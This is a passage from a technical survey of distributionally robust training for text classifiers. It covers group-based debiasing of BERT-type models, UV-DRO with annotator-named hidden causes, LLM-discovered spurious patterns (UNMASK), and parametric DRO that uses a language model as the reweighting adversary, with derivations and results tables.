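In *Robust Debias*, Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) used groups to reduce stereotypes in BERT and three related models. Their data came from HolisticBias, which combines sentence templates with 594 terms for describing people, in 13 categories such as age, religion and body type. The models had to predict a hidden word for the person described.

The RobustDebias method groups sentences with a second network, an autoencoder, rather than using the demographic categories directly as groups. The autoencoder compresses each sentence and assigns it to one of six latent groups. Its training gives more weight to sentences from rare demographic categories. The language model then trains on the highest losses within each group.

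The table shows how often the models ranked a stereotypical completion above an anti-stereotypical one on the StereoSet benchmark, after training on sentences about gender, race and religion. The ideal is 50%.

| Model | Average loss | Group DRO on categories | Latent groups without categories | RobustDebias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59.2% | 59.8% | 53.3% | 52.3% |
| RoBERTa | 65.1% | 58.6% | 55.2% | 54.9% |
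| DistilBERT | 59.2% | 58.8% | 54.7% | 53.8% |
| ALBERT | 62.4% | 60.6% | 56.6% | 55.9% |

RobustDebias came closest to 50% on all four models, without weakening their preference for meaningful over nonsensical completions. Latent groups that ignore the categories produced most of the gain. The demographic information added between 0.3 and 1.1 points, which could be chance because Gandhi and colleagues trained each model only once.

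The comparison with older methods is less informative than it looks. Gandhi and colleagues' formula for group DRO weights each group's loss by the group's share of the batch, which gives the average loss. Their version of topic CVaR selects the highest losses within each topic, whereas Oren and colleagues keep the topics whole. Their topic CVaR did poorly on another stereotype test, which Gandhi and colleagues attribute to LDA topics unrelated to demographic bias.

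HolisticBias supplies the categories, and the autoencoder turns them into groups. In principle, the set covers changes in the proportions of those groups. But a stereotype score measures which of two sentences a model rates higher, so it doesn't test how the model performs when those proportions change.

### Changes inside a group

The main objection to all these sets is that they cover only changes in the proportions of groups. This is true of the guarantee. Suppose 90% of reviews have a loss of 1 and the other 10%, written in a regional dialect, have a loss of 11. The average loss is 2, which is also the worst-case loss for reviews under group DRO. If the model is then used on a website where everyone writes in that dialect, its loss is 11.

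Real models show milder versions of this. In the examples Oren and colleagues give, topic CVaR predicts typical Yelp remarks, such as "huge servings, so plenty for leftovers", better than average-loss training does, but it does worse on reviews that mention an accident or an old address. Demographic categories have the same weakness. Sentences about women and sentences about men both belong to the category "gender", so a model can perform equally well on every category and still have a large gap between women and men.

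This restriction also makes groups useful. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) points out that a KL set wide enough for demographic shifts also contains changes inside each group that are unrelated to demographics, and that these can determine the worst case. A KL set just wide enough to move a minority from 10% to 50% of the data also allows the easiest 40% of the texts in both groups to be deleted while the shares stay at 90% and 10%, and few real shifts look like this.

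The same work objects that group DRO can't change how common a demographic group is among positive examples without also changing it among negative ones. This is true if the groups are purely demographic, but if they combine the attribute and the label, as on MultiNLI, the adversary can change the two frequencies separately. More generally, splitting a group in the right place turns any change inside it into a change in proportions, so the dialect reviews stop being a problem once they have their own group.

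If groups are split too finely, the adversary can again pick out the garbled texts, because in the limit every text is its own group. Xie and colleagues warn of this for very fine domains. Smaller groups also give noisier estimates of the loss. Sagawa and colleagues tested finer, imprecise groups on photographs of faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the misleading attribute was gender. They replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups instead of 4. Training on these groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 78.9% on the original groups, compared with 86.7% for training on the original groups and 37.8% for average-loss training. Imprecise groups can therefore work well, at least if one of the attributes is closely related to the misleading one.

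Another approach is to let the distribution within each group change slightly. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) proposes a set with two levels, one for changes in the group proportions and one for changes within each group. Group DRO is the special case in which the second level allows no change. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) also treats the distribution of each group as uncertain.

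The limit on the second level, where the adversary selects the worst part of each group, needs careful choice because it can change which group the model trains on. In the toy corpus, with the garbled text counted as news, an adversary that must keep at least 10% of a group can raise the loss on news to at most 1.8, and reviews remain the worst group. If it may keep as little as 5%, it can build a news distribution that is 22% garbled and has a loss of 2.5, and the model trains on that instead.

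The stereotype experiments suggest that combining groups with high-loss selection may still work better than using either alone. On BERT, selecting the highest losses without groups gave a stereotype score of 65.9%, worse than average-loss training, while selecting them within demographic categories gave 55.7%. This evidence is tentative because each method was run only once and the stereotype score isn't a worst-case loss.

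In practice, sets built from groups protect against somewhat more than their guarantee covers. The best evidence is the gain on hotel reviews, which were not in any of the training topics. But hotel reviews are similar to restaurant reviews, so the protection may not extend to larger shifts, such as those between WildChat users.

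## Sets built from the causes that annotators name

Groups help only if the data record the attribute that will change, and that attribute is often missing. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations*, Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang (2020) asked people to supply the missing information. Annotators see a training example with its label and suggest a further reason why the input has that label. Training then prepares the model for changes in how common those reasons are.

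### A hidden cause of heart disease

Srivastava and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts heart disease (y) from a patient's recorded features (x), such as obesity. Obesity predicts heart disease well in the general population, but less well at a rehabilitation centre full of former smokers, who are often underweight yet have a high risk of heart disease. If smoking is not recorded, it is an unmeasured variable, c.

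Suppose that 5% of thin non-smokers and 40% of thin smokers have heart disease. If 10% of the thin patients in the training data smoke, 8.5% of thin patients have heart disease. At a centre where half of them smoke, the figure is 22.5%. The probability of the label given x has changed, so a set that lets only the inputs shift can't contain this case. But the risk for thin smokers is the same in both places, and so is the risk for thin non-smokers. In general, the method requires that

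p_train(y given x, c) = p_test(y given x, c).

Once c is included, the shift is an ordinary covariate shift. This requires x and c together to block every path in the causal graph between the label and whatever determines whether a case is in the training or test data. If patients at the centre also get worse medical care, c must include that care as well as smoking. The training data can't show whether c is complete.

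For text, c could be the writer's community. A set over x and c can then include a change in how many of the posts with a reclaimed slur come from the community that reclaimed it.

### Why c is needed only in training

The trained model takes only x as input, so it can be used without knowing whether a new patient smokes. The variable c only determines which training examples the adversary can make more common as a group. Training requires a sample from p(c given x, y) for each example, which is roughly what an annotator provides.

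The annotator has to see the label, because a guess at c from x alone adds no information to x. In the example, 10% of thin patients smoke, but 47% of thin patients with heart disease do. Srivastava and colleagues tested this in a simulation that predicted pregnancy from the patient's own report and a noisy clinical measurement. The share of patients who lied ranged from 5% to 80% across the training sets and was 80% in the test set. When lying was rare in the training data, average-loss training relied on the patients' reports. DRO relied more on the clinical measurement and had a lower test error, but only if the simulation drew c using the label.

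Robustness here raises the loss on the training population, because the model must make the same prediction for thin smokers and thin non-smokers. If the adversary can raise the share of smokers among thin patients from 10% to 50%, a prediction of 22.5% minimizes the worst-case log loss. Compared with predicting 8.5%, this lowers the worst-case loss from 0.62 to 0.53 but raises the training loss from 0.29 to 0.36. When only the inputs shift, there is no such trade-off for a sufficiently flexible model, because the best prediction for each input stays the same.

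### The set and its estimator

DRO over unmeasured variables (UV-DRO) applies the CVaR limit to pairs of x and c:

min over θ of max over q(x, c) ≤ p(x, c)/α of E_q[r(x, c)], where r(x, c) = E[ℓ(x, y; θ) given x, c].

The set contains every subpopulation of size at least α that is definable from x and c. If c is the same for every example, only the inputs can shift. At the other extreme, if c reveals the label, the adversary can pick out individual labels, including wrong ones. This is a real risk because annotators see the label and may just restate it in their answers.

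Most pairs of x and c occur only once, so r(x, c) has to be estimated from similar examples. Srivastava and colleagues use the same smoothing as Duchi and colleagues, with a second distance added. Training minimises R/α + η over θ and η, where

R = min over B ≥ 0 of { √( (1/n) Σᵢ max(ℓᵢ − (1/n) Σⱼ(Bᵢⱼ − Bⱼᵢ) − η, 0)² ) + (L/n²) Σᵢⱼ (‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ + ‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖) Bᵢⱼ }.

As before, Bᵢⱼ is the loss moved from example i to example j, and L is the penalty per unit of distance. Suppose the model does badly on thin patients whose annotators named smoking, and well on other thin patients. Without the second distance, the excess loss could move to the other thin patients with almost no penalty. The second distance penalizes that move, so much of the loss stays with the first group and training has to reduce it.

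The annotations are free text, so nobody has to list the possible causes in advance. Srivastava and colleagues used the sentence-embedding program Sent2Vec to turn each annotation into a vector, then measured the distances between vectors. This brings back a weakness of embedding distances, since sentences with opposite meanings, such as "he was armed" and "he was not armed", may have similar vectors.

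### How good the annotations must be

Annotators will rarely name the true cause exactly. Srivastava and colleagues bound the damage with two functions: f translates true causes into annotations, and g translates annotations back into causes. Let K_f and K_g be the most that each can stretch distances. The worst-case loss of the model trained on annotations then exceeds the best achievable value, R*, by at most

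(K_f K_g − 1) R* + (LM/α)(K_g A_f + A_g),

where M is the highest possible loss. A_f is the average Wasserstein distance between the annotations an example might receive and the translations of its true causes. A_g is the same for the translation back.

The first term is small if similar causes get similar annotations, whether or not the annotations name the cause. If annotators consistently mentioned racism for stops in one district and gangs for stops in another, their answers could serve as a proxy for the district.

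The second term measures noise, and the bound is very sensitive to it. The experiments use L = 1 and α = 0.2. With those values and a maximum loss of 5, annotation errors of only 0.01 in each direction can add 0.5 to the loss. Nobody can calculate the bound for a real task, because it requires the true causes, so it is more useful as a description of what good annotations look like. To reduce noise, Srivastava and colleagues gave each annotator many examples, which keeps the wording consistent, and averaged several annotations per example.

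### Rotated digits and police stops

The first experiment with human annotators used 4,000 images of handwritten digits. In the training data, 10% of the images were upside down and another 10% were partly covered. In the test data, all the images were upside down. Crowdworkers saw each training image alongside its correct digit and answered the question "What transformation do you think happened to the image?"

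The second experiment used 2,000 records of police stops in New York, 80% from Manhattan and 20% from Brooklyn. All test cases came from Brooklyn. The model used the officer's stated reasons for a stop, such as "furtive movements", to predict whether it led to an arrest. Crowdworkers saw a description of the person and the stop, including whether there was an arrest, and wrote down the factors they thought had led to that outcome. Both experiments used logistic regression. The table shows test accuracy.

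| Training | Digits | Police stops |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 43% | 60.5% |
| Joint or input-only DRO | 41–43% | No gain |
| UV-DRO, shuffled annotations | 42% | No gain |
| UV-DRO, crowdworkers' annotations | 48% | 62% |
| UV-DRO, true rotation or location | 52% | About 64% |

Using the crowdworkers' answers gave about half of the gain from using the true variable. The shuffled annotations are a good control because they keep the method and its settings but remove the link between an example and its cause. Shuffling between 2% and 75% of the annotations lowered accuracy roughly in proportion to the share shuffled.

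Annotators had an advantage in the digit task because they already knew from the question that the relevant cause was a transformation of the image. The police task is more realistic, and the gain there was only 1.5 points. In its annotations, words such as "racist" and "homeless" were associated with Brooklyn, and "weapon" and "gang" with Manhattan.

Some of the information in the annotations may come from the label. A classifier predicted the borough correctly 61.3% of the time from the recorded features alone. Accuracy rose to 64.8% when the words of the annotations were added, and to 65.9% when the arrest label was added instead. But the label can't explain the whole gain in the main experiment, because joint DRO can also use the label and did no better than average-loss training.

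Neither experiment classifies text. The annotations are text, but the inputs are pixels and a list of police observations. Documents would be harder to use as inputs, because the smoothing needs meaningful distances between inputs as well as between causes.

### Language models as annotators

Asking people about every training example is expensive, so several later methods use a language model instead. The closest counterpart to UV-DRO comes from work on estimating treatment effects. In *VIGOR+* (2025), the language model names a hidden cause, chooses a type of distribution for it, and estimates the parameters for each person, and the method then samples a value of c for everyone. *Mitigating Hidden Confounding by Progressive Confounder Imputation via Large Language Models* (2025) includes each person's outcome in the prompt, as UV-DRO requires. These samples could in principle replace the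 crowdworkers' answers, but the methods were designed to estimate treatment effects, not to train text classifiers.

For text classifiers, the language model usually names attributes of the whole dataset. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK* (a different Srivastava), automated this from discovery to retraining:

1. GPT-4o reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each with a line of code that checks whether a text has the pattern.
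2. A statistical filter keeps patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data, and selects the top ten.
3. GPT-4o edits texts to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and a second language model checks the result. If the classifier's probability for the associated label drops clearly, the classifier relies on the pattern.
4. The code sorts the training data into groups by pattern and label, and the classifier trains on these groups.

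The best method for toxic comments in step 4 retrained only the last layer of the network on groups of equal size. This involves no adversary, so the experiment tests the named attributes rather than DRO itself. The table shows results for BERT on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not. The evaluation groups combine the label with eight identities, such as Muslim, black or female.

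| Source of the training groups | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (average-loss training) | 59.0% | 92.6% |
| Single words associated with a label | 64.8% | 90.4% |
| Single words, after the statistical filter | 68.2% | 90.5% |
| Language model's patterns, unfiltered | 65.1% | 89.7% |
| Full procedure | 71.8% | 91.0% |

Earlier work with hand-labelled groups had reached 70.1%, so the automatic groups were about as good. But naming the right identities was not essential, because groups based on the single words, which were all insults, still produced over two-thirds of the gain. The full procedure's advantage over the single words also depends on the training method. With a method that trains a small model on the patterns alone and teaches the main model what is left, the single words did better, reaching 69.3% compared with 66.0% for the full procedure.

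### How often the named attributes match real failures

On CivilComments, the ten selected patterns covered six of the eight identities, all except "male" and "female". The other patterns included derogatory terms, interjections and frequent use of "you".

On MultiNLI, GPT-4o found the known misleading patterns, such as negation and words shared by the two sentences. By the test in step 3, BERT relied on nine of the ten selected patterns and RoBERTa on six. The pattern that failed the test for BERT, "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, had the strongest association with a label in the data. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong association doesn't guarantee that a model uses the pattern. That is true in general, but this pattern may have failed only because it is so rare. Removing it lowered the predicted probability by 7.4 points on average,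 more than removing either of two patterns that passed.

Training on the MultiNLI patterns also helped on HANS, a test set where the patterns mislead because two sentences often share most of their words although one doesn't follow from the other. A version of the small-model method raised BERT's accuracy there from 52.4%, barely above chance, to 65.0%. But retraining the last layer, which had worked best on CivilComments, lowered BERT's worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI from 62% to 38%, so even good attributes evidently need a training method that suits them.

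The test in step 3 shows that a classifier relies on a pattern, but not that this is a mistake. On film reviews, all the selected patterns were sentiment words such as "awful", and the test rejected all 13 that it could check. Ravuru and Srivastava consider these rejections correct, because a sentiment classifier should use such words. By the same logic, a toxicity classifier should use "idiot" and "stupid", yet derogatory terms passed the test with the largest effect of all, 67 points. An uncertainty set based on this attribute would include an implausible shift, in which comments full of insults are mostly non-toxic.

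### Familiar causes and shared blind spots

People tend to name what they already know. In *Beyond Testers' Biases*, Yang, Rustogi and colleagues (2023) had 20 graduate students look for failures in a model that detects opinions on feminism or climate change. Working alone, participants increasingly returned to kinds of concepts they had already covered. With a language model's suggestions, they identified 58% more concepts worth testing. They found about 11 failures per session either way, but Yang and colleagues expect a difference in longer sessions.

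Across four tasks, the language model's own lists contained 91% of the concepts that people had named. The lists tended to miss very specific concepts and combinations, such as the use of fossil fuels in developing countries. The 91% figure measures agreement with people, so it does not account for causes that both people and the model overlook.

Agreement between language models has the same limitation, since the models may miss the same things. When Ravuru and Srivastava replaced GPT-4o with an open-weight model, eight of the final ten patterns were similar, which is good for reproducibility. The risk is greater when a language model checks its own guesses, as in the work on treatment effects, where the model that proposes a hidden cause also fills in the outcomes used to test it. Using a second model as the judge, as Ravuru and Srivastava do, should help somewhat.

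Language models can also miss patterns that are in the data. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted artificial correlations in 1,000 texts, such as one between Croatian and heavy emoji use. A language model asked to find correlations detected them only some of the time, and its answers changed when the same texts came in a different order. Their method was more reliable. It uses a language model's internal activations to mark each text for thousands of concepts, then counts which concepts occur together. On CivilComments, it linked offensive language to race, religion and gender, including the attribute that GPT-4o had missed. But Jiang and colleagues didn't train a classifier on these findings.

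Another option is to start from errors. In *DISCERN*, Menon and Srivastava (2024) use two language models to describe in words where a text classifier systematically fails. This keeps the search close to real failures, but limits it to those that occur in the available data.

An attribute is useful only if someone can tell which texts have it. Code can check this consistently, but Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that code can't capture topic, style or meaning. Language models can label such attributes but make some errors, so *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (2023) had GPT-3.5 label every text twice and kept only the labels that matched. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024), human help with the labelling instructions raised accuracy by 4% to 9%. People may therefore be more useful for correcting a language model's definitions than for annotating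 every text.

### Causes that never vary

A cause that annotators name can be real and still irrelevant, because its frequency may never change in deployment. Annotators might correctly say that smoking explains a heart attack, but if every hospital has the same share of smokers, preparing for a change in that share only lowers average performance. Neither the annotations nor the test in step 3 can show whether a cause's frequency will change.

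Records of use can show which of the attributes named by annotators vary in practice. With logs split by month, user and place, like those of Seegmiller and Preum, a developer could count how often each attribute occurs in each part. Prompt length and formatting instructions would be good attributes to check, since both seem to have increased over time in WildChat. An attribute with a stable share could be dropped or given a tighter limit. This check works only for changes that have already begun, so for a new product or a new country the developer still has to rely on the annotators' judgement.

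## A language model as the adversary

A developer may have neither group labels nor annotators. Michel and colleagues add that collecting demographic labels is expensive and ethically fraught. Their method, parametric DRO (P-DRO), uses a language model as the adversary. While a classifier learns its task, the language model learns which kinds of labelled text the classifier currently gets wrong, and the classifier's training gives those texts more weight.

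### The set

Let q_ψ(x, y) be the probability that a language model with parameters ψ assigns to text x with label y. P-DRO aims to solve

min over θ of max over ψ with KL(q_ψ‖p) ≤ κ of E_{q_ψ}[ℓ(x, y; θ)].

The uncertainty set contains every distribution that some setting of ψ can express and that lies within κ nats of the data distribution p. The ordinary KL set contains all distributions within that radius, including ones that upweight a handful of unrelated texts. The uncertainty set therefore depends on the choice of language model, and a bigram model and a transformer give different sets at the same radius.

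Language models normally have no place for a label. Michel and colleagues add one by putting a special token in front of the text, one token for each label. The language model then predicts the label token and every word after it:

q_ψ(x, y) = q_ψ(y) · q_ψ(x₁ given y) · q_ψ(x₂ given y, x₁) · …

The adversary can thus change both how common a label is and how the texts with that label read, so it is not limited to covariate shift.

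Taken literally, the constraint on the radius can exclude every neural language model. Such a model gives some probability to practically every string, so KL(q_ψ‖p) is infinite if p gives zero probability to even one of them. Michel and colleagues note this problem for the case where a finite training sample stands in for p. In practice, they replace the constraint with a penalty and check the divergence only roughly, on validation texts, when they choose the final model.

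### BiasedSST

Michel and colleagues built a dataset with a known misleading pattern from SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. They put "so ," in front of 95% of the negative sentences and 5% of the positive ones. This doesn't change the sentiment, but a classifier that uses only the opening is right on 95% of the training data. It is wrong on every positive sentence that begins with "so ," and every negative sentence that doesn't. A model trained to minimize average loss learned roughly this shortcut, with an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of 2%.

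Half of the test sentences with each label begin with "so ,", to give all four groups enough examples. Michel and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training data when they compute average accuracy.

The word "so" is on most lists of stop words, which people usually delete before fitting a topic model. Michel and colleagues had to keep the stop words for the topic-based method in their comparison, because otherwise no topic could have reflected the pattern involving "so". A language model processes every word in order, so using one doesn't require deciding whether to delete stop words.

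Michel and colleagues' 2022 paper describes the link the other way round, with "so ," attached to positive labels. Michel's thesis contains both descriptions, in successive chapters. The later wording is probably a mistake, since both papers report the same results for average-loss training.

### From probabilities to weights

Michel and colleagues reweight the existing training texts, although the most direct approach would be to train the classifier on texts that the adversary generates. Generated texts would be the classifier's only source of supervision, so if the language model began to produce nonsense, the classifier would learn from it.

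The correct weight is the likelihood ratio q_ψ/p, but nobody knows p(x, y) for a sentence. As a substitute they use a second language model, q_ψ₀, which is the maximum-likelihood fit to the labelled training texts. They freeze this copy and start the adversary from the same parameters. The weight of a training text is

w(x, y) = q_ψ(x, y) / q_ψ₀(x, y),

and the classifier minimises the average of w·ℓ over the training data. At the first step all the weights are 1, so training begins as average-loss training.

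BiasedSST shows how little the adversary has to change. Suppose both labels are equally common and the frozen copy has learned the exact frequency of "so ," after each label token. The adversary then gives "so ," a probability of 0.5 after both label tokens and changes nothing else.

| Label | Begins with "so ," | Share of training data | Probability of this kind of opening, frozen copy | Same, adversary | Weight |
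|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Yes | 47.5% | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Negative | No | 2.5% | 0.05 | 0.50 | 10 |
| Positive | Yes | 2.5% | 0.05 | 0.50 | 10 |
| Positive | No | 47.5% | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

With these weights, each group makes up a quarter of the data. This distribution is 0.83 nats from the original, and the shortcut's accuracy on it is no better than chance. The adversary only had to learn that "so" had become more likely after one token and less likely after another, which required no new texts or group labels.

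For each training text, P-DRO uses the language model to compute two probabilities and divides one by the other. It never generates text with the model, so although the adversary may well shift probability towards sentences nobody has collected, the classifier is never trained on them. *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) groups P-DRO with other methods that represent the adversary's distribution by a parameterised model. Some of those methods, such as Wen and Yang's generative sets, draw samples outside the support of the training data.

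Dividing by the frozen copy also cancels errors common to both models. If both give some idiom a tenth of its true probability, texts with that idiom still have a weight of 1. But the weights need not average 1, as exact likelihood ratios would. If the adversary comes to fit all the training texts better than the frozen copy does, all the weights rise. This should do little harm to the classifier, because its optimiser, Adam, rescales the gradients.

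A text's weight is the product of its tokens' probability ratios, so a long text can get an extreme weight. Michel and colleagues tested P-DRO on single sentences and tweets, where this problem is mild. Long documents would probably need some correction.

### The distribution the adversary aims for

The classifier's weighted loss can also be written as an average over the adversary's own distribution:

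E_p[(q_ψ/q_ψ₀) ℓ] = E_{q_ψ}[(p/q_ψ₀) ℓ].

The adversary has to make this as large as possible while staying within the radius. After each update one would have to find the nearest language model inside the set, which is a hard optimisation problem of its own. Michel and colleagues replace the hard limit with a penalty at a fixed price τ, a step known as Lagrangian relaxation:

𝓛(ψ) = E_{q_ψ}[(p/q_ψ₀) ℓ] − τ (KL(q_ψ‖p) − κ).

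The frozen copy is supposed to approximate p, so they treat the ratio p/q_ψ₀ as a constant. With this constant set to 1, writing out the KL divergence gives

𝓛(ψ) = E_{q_ψ}[ℓ − τ log(q_ψ/p)] + τκ

= −τ E_{q_ψ}[log( q_ψ / (p exp(ℓ/τ)) )] + τκ

= −τ KL(q_ψ‖q\*) + τ log Z + τκ,

where

q\*(x, y) = p(x, y) exp(ℓ(x, y; θ)/τ) / Z and Z = E_p[exp(ℓ/τ)].

Only the first term depends on ψ. The best adversary is therefore the language model closest to q\*.

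This target is exactly the worst distribution in the ordinary KL set at temperature τ, and P-DRO trains a language model to imitate it. If the imitation and the frozen copy were both perfect, the weights would be the same as those of the ordinary KL set, including the weight on garbled text. Any advantage over that set must therefore come from imperfections in the imitation.

Chatbot training uses the same algebra. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) explains that maximising a reward minus τ times the KL divergence from a reference model moves the trained model toward the reference distribution reweighted by exp(reward/τ). In P-DRO, the training data correspond to the reference model and the classifier's loss to the reward.

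P-DRO uses a language model rather than the weights exp(ℓ/τ)/Z, which need none. *Imagine Beyond!* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning, gives one reason to avoid such weights: they can change abruptly when the classifier's outputs barely change. At τ = 0.01, the value Michel and colleagues used for toxicity detection and as the starting point on BiasedSST, a rise of 0.05 in a text's loss multiplies exp(ℓ/τ) by 148. A language model changes by small gradient steps, so the weights it gives to texts change more slowly.

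### Reversing the divergence

Minimising KL(q_ψ‖q\*) directly is hard for two reasons. The expectation runs over q_ψ, so each gradient step requires samples from the language model, and gradients estimated this way are very noisy. The formula also contains the unknown p(x, y) inside the logarithm. Michel and colleagues get round both problems by swapping the arguments and minimising KL(q\*‖q_ψ). Apart from a term that doesn't depend on ψ, this is

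L_adv(ψ) = −(1/Z) E_p[ exp(ℓ/τ) log q_ψ(x, y) ].

This is ordinary language-model training with each text weighted in proportion to exp(ℓ/τ). The expectation is over the training data, so training doesn't require sampling from the language model or knowing p.

Michel and colleagues call the swap "a rather crude approximation". They cite *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction* (Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues, 2016), which made the same swap to train systems for translation and speech recognition. If the model can match its target exactly, both directions lead to the same solution. Norouzi and colleagues also show that the gap between the two divergences depends on how unevenly the model's log-probabilities differ from the target's, so the gap vanishes as the model approaches the target. Their target stayed fixed during training, but in P-DRO the target moves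 whenever the classifier changes, so the adversary may never get close to it.

When the model can't match the target, the directions give different answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that KL(target‖model) penalises the model for missing anything the target covers, which tends to spread the model over the whole target. KL(model‖target) penalises it only where it puts probability itself, so it can settle on one part of the target and ignore the rest. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) blames this second behaviour for the loss of variety in language models trained on right-or-wrong rewards. (The textbook calls KL(target‖model) the forward divergence, while Michel and colleagues call it the reverse one.)

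In an extreme case on BiasedSST, the target q\* puts 49% of the probability on each of the two rare groups and 1% on each of the common ones. The adversary q_ψ is too simple to model the link between the opening and the label, so it can set only the overall share of positive labels and the overall share of texts that open with "so ,". Minimising KL(q_ψ‖q\*) puts about 95% of the probability on one rare group and almost none on the other, whereas minimising KL(q\*‖q_ψ) gives every group 25%.

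The swapped version protects both rare groups, but it assigns half of its probability to texts the classifier already gets right. Even after perfect training, the worst-case loss it finds is too low, so it gives no upper bound on the loss over the set. A transformer that reads the label token first can connect the opening with the label, so it should underestimate the worst-case loss by much less.

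### The running normaliser

Z is an average over the whole training set, and it changes with every update of the classifier. Recomputing it at each step would require running the classifier on every text. Estimating it from the current batch alone takes little computation but is biased.

The toy corpus of news, reviews and garbled text shows the size of the bias. At τ = 1 the true Z is about 33, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% of garbled text. In the many 64-text batches without garbled text, the estimate of Z is only about 3.1. A news story in such a batch then gets a weight of 0.87 in the adversary's loss instead of 0.08, which is more than ten times the correct weight.

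Michel and colleagues compromise by averaging over the last k batches:

Z̃ = (sum of exp(ℓ/τ) over all texts in the last k batches) / (number of those texts).

With k = 5, only about 4% of the windows on the toy corpus contain no garbled text. A larger k makes such windows rarer but includes older losses, which may differ from the current classifier's. Michel and colleagues set k to 10 for toxicity detection and varied it between 1 and 10 on BiasedSST.

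### The training loop

The adversary in the main experiments was a small transformer of the GPT-2 type with 6 layers. Training went as follows:

1. Train the language model on WikiText-103, a general text corpus, and then on the labelled training texts with their label tokens. Save one frozen copy, ψ₀, and start the adversary ψ from the same parameters.
2. Draw a batch of up to about 64 labelled texts.
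3. Compute the classifier's loss ℓ on each text, and the text's probability under the adversary and under the frozen copy.
4. Update the classifier to lower the average of (q_ψ/q_ψ₀)·ℓ.
5. In the same step, update Z̃ and change the adversary to lower the average of −exp(ℓ/τ) log q_ψ / Z̃.
6. Repeat from step 2, saving the adversary at the end of every pass over the data. The saved adversaries later help to choose among the saved classifiers.

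Both updates use the values from step 3, so neither depends on the other. Step 1 uses the general corpus because the labelled datasets are fairly small, and the extra text improved the language model's fit. Plain gradient descent was more stable than Adam for the adversary's updates.

The loop takes a lot of computation because the language model computes probabilities for its entire vocabulary at every word, while the classifier needs only one set of probabilities per text. In their later paper, Michel and colleagues list this heavy computation among P-DRO's drawbacks, along with its extra settings and its need for a generative model that gives exact probabilities.

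### A test on two clouds of points

Michel and colleagues tested whether the original game could be solved directly, without these approximations, on a problem simple enough to try. They drew 10,000 points in the plane from two normal distributions, or domains, one 50 times as common as the other. Each domain had a different boundary between the two classes, and the classifier was a logistic regression that couldn't fit both boundaries.

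The adversary was a single normal distribution of fixed width, and it could change only the position of its centre. It modelled the points without their labels, so the rule linking points to classes stayed the same. For two such distributions the KL divergence is

KL = ‖μ − μ₀‖² / (2σ²),

where μ and μ₀ are the centres and σ is the width. A KL limit is therefore just a limit on how far the centre may move, and the adversary can obey it exactly. Michel and colleagues measured the distance from the frozen copy, because the divergence from the real two-part data has no simple formula.

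The table gives mean accuracy over ten runs, with the standard deviation.

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-domain accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 84.66% ± 0.10 | 49.75% ± 0.05 |
| Bare game, no limit on the adversary | 49.97% ± 0.10 | 49.85% ± 0.10 |
| Game with a KL limit | 76.63% ± 9.93 | 58.41% ± 9.25 |
| Full method (penalty and swapped KL) | 76.97% ± 0.43 | 64.32% ± 1.31 |

The bare game diverged every time and left a classifier no better than guessing. A likely reason is that, as the adversary's centre moves away from the frozen copy, the ratio of the two densities grows exponentially in the direction of the movement, so a few extreme points end up with nearly all the weight. In the full method, the best centre is the average of the training points weighted by exp(ℓ/τ), and this average can't leave the region where the data lie.

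The full method's clearest advantage is stability, since the standard deviation of worst-domain accuracy fell from 9.25 to 1.31. The gain of 5.9 points over the KL limit is less certain, at about twice its standard error. Michel and colleagues report the best of four values of κ and of τ, which favours both methods over the bare game. The last row also changes two things at once, so the test doesn't show how much the penalty and the swap each contributed.

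### What the language model adds to plausibility

Using a language model as the adversary does not restrict P-DRO to natural text. A text's weight is its probability under the adversary divided by its probability under the frozen copy, so the naturalness of the text cancels out. For example, a fluent review with a log-probability of −60 under both models has a weight of 1. A garbled string whose log-probability rises from −200 under the frozen copy to −195 under the adversary has a weight of 148, although both models assign it a far lower probability than the review. P-DRO has no test for whether people would produce a given text or mixture of texts.

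Using a language model as the adversary favours patterns that the model can learn. At τ = 0.01, nearly all of the adversary's training signal comes from the few texts with the highest losses. When those are positive reviews that begin with "so ,", every gradient step makes "so" more likely after the positive label token, which raises the weight of all such reviews at once. Gradient steps on randomly mislabelled reviews have much less in common and partly cancel. The adversary would have to memorise those reviews to raise their weight and no others'.

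*Modeling the Second Player* does not test this explanation directly, but the later paper by Michel and colleagues proposes much the same hypothesis, that such an adversary has trouble fitting noise and concentrates on systematic failures. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) builds a similar idea into its uncertainty set. It assumes that, for a given label, simple features define the groups that become more common in practice, and it limits how much information the adversary may use to pick texts. Mislabelled examples share no simple feature, so the limited adversary can't group them together. P-DRO has no such explicit limit. A 6-layer transformer can memorise many sentences if trained for long enough, and the weights it gives to texts would then drift towards those of the ordinary KL set.

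Michel and colleagues repeated the BiasedSST experiment with a one-layer LSTM, an older and weaker kind of network, as the adversary. Its perplexity was 227, compared with 49.8 for the transformer. Worst-group accuracy was 43.7% with the LSTM and 35.0% with the transformer. The results varied by several points between runs, and the two versions searched over different settings, so this doesn't show that a weaker language model makes the classifier more robust, but it gives no sign that a better model of English does. On BiasedSST the adversary has to learn only how often "so ," follows each label, which even a very poor language model can do.

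That also makes BiasedSST an easy case. A shift between dialects or topics changes many words slightly, and a stronger language model might well be worth the extra compute for such a shift.

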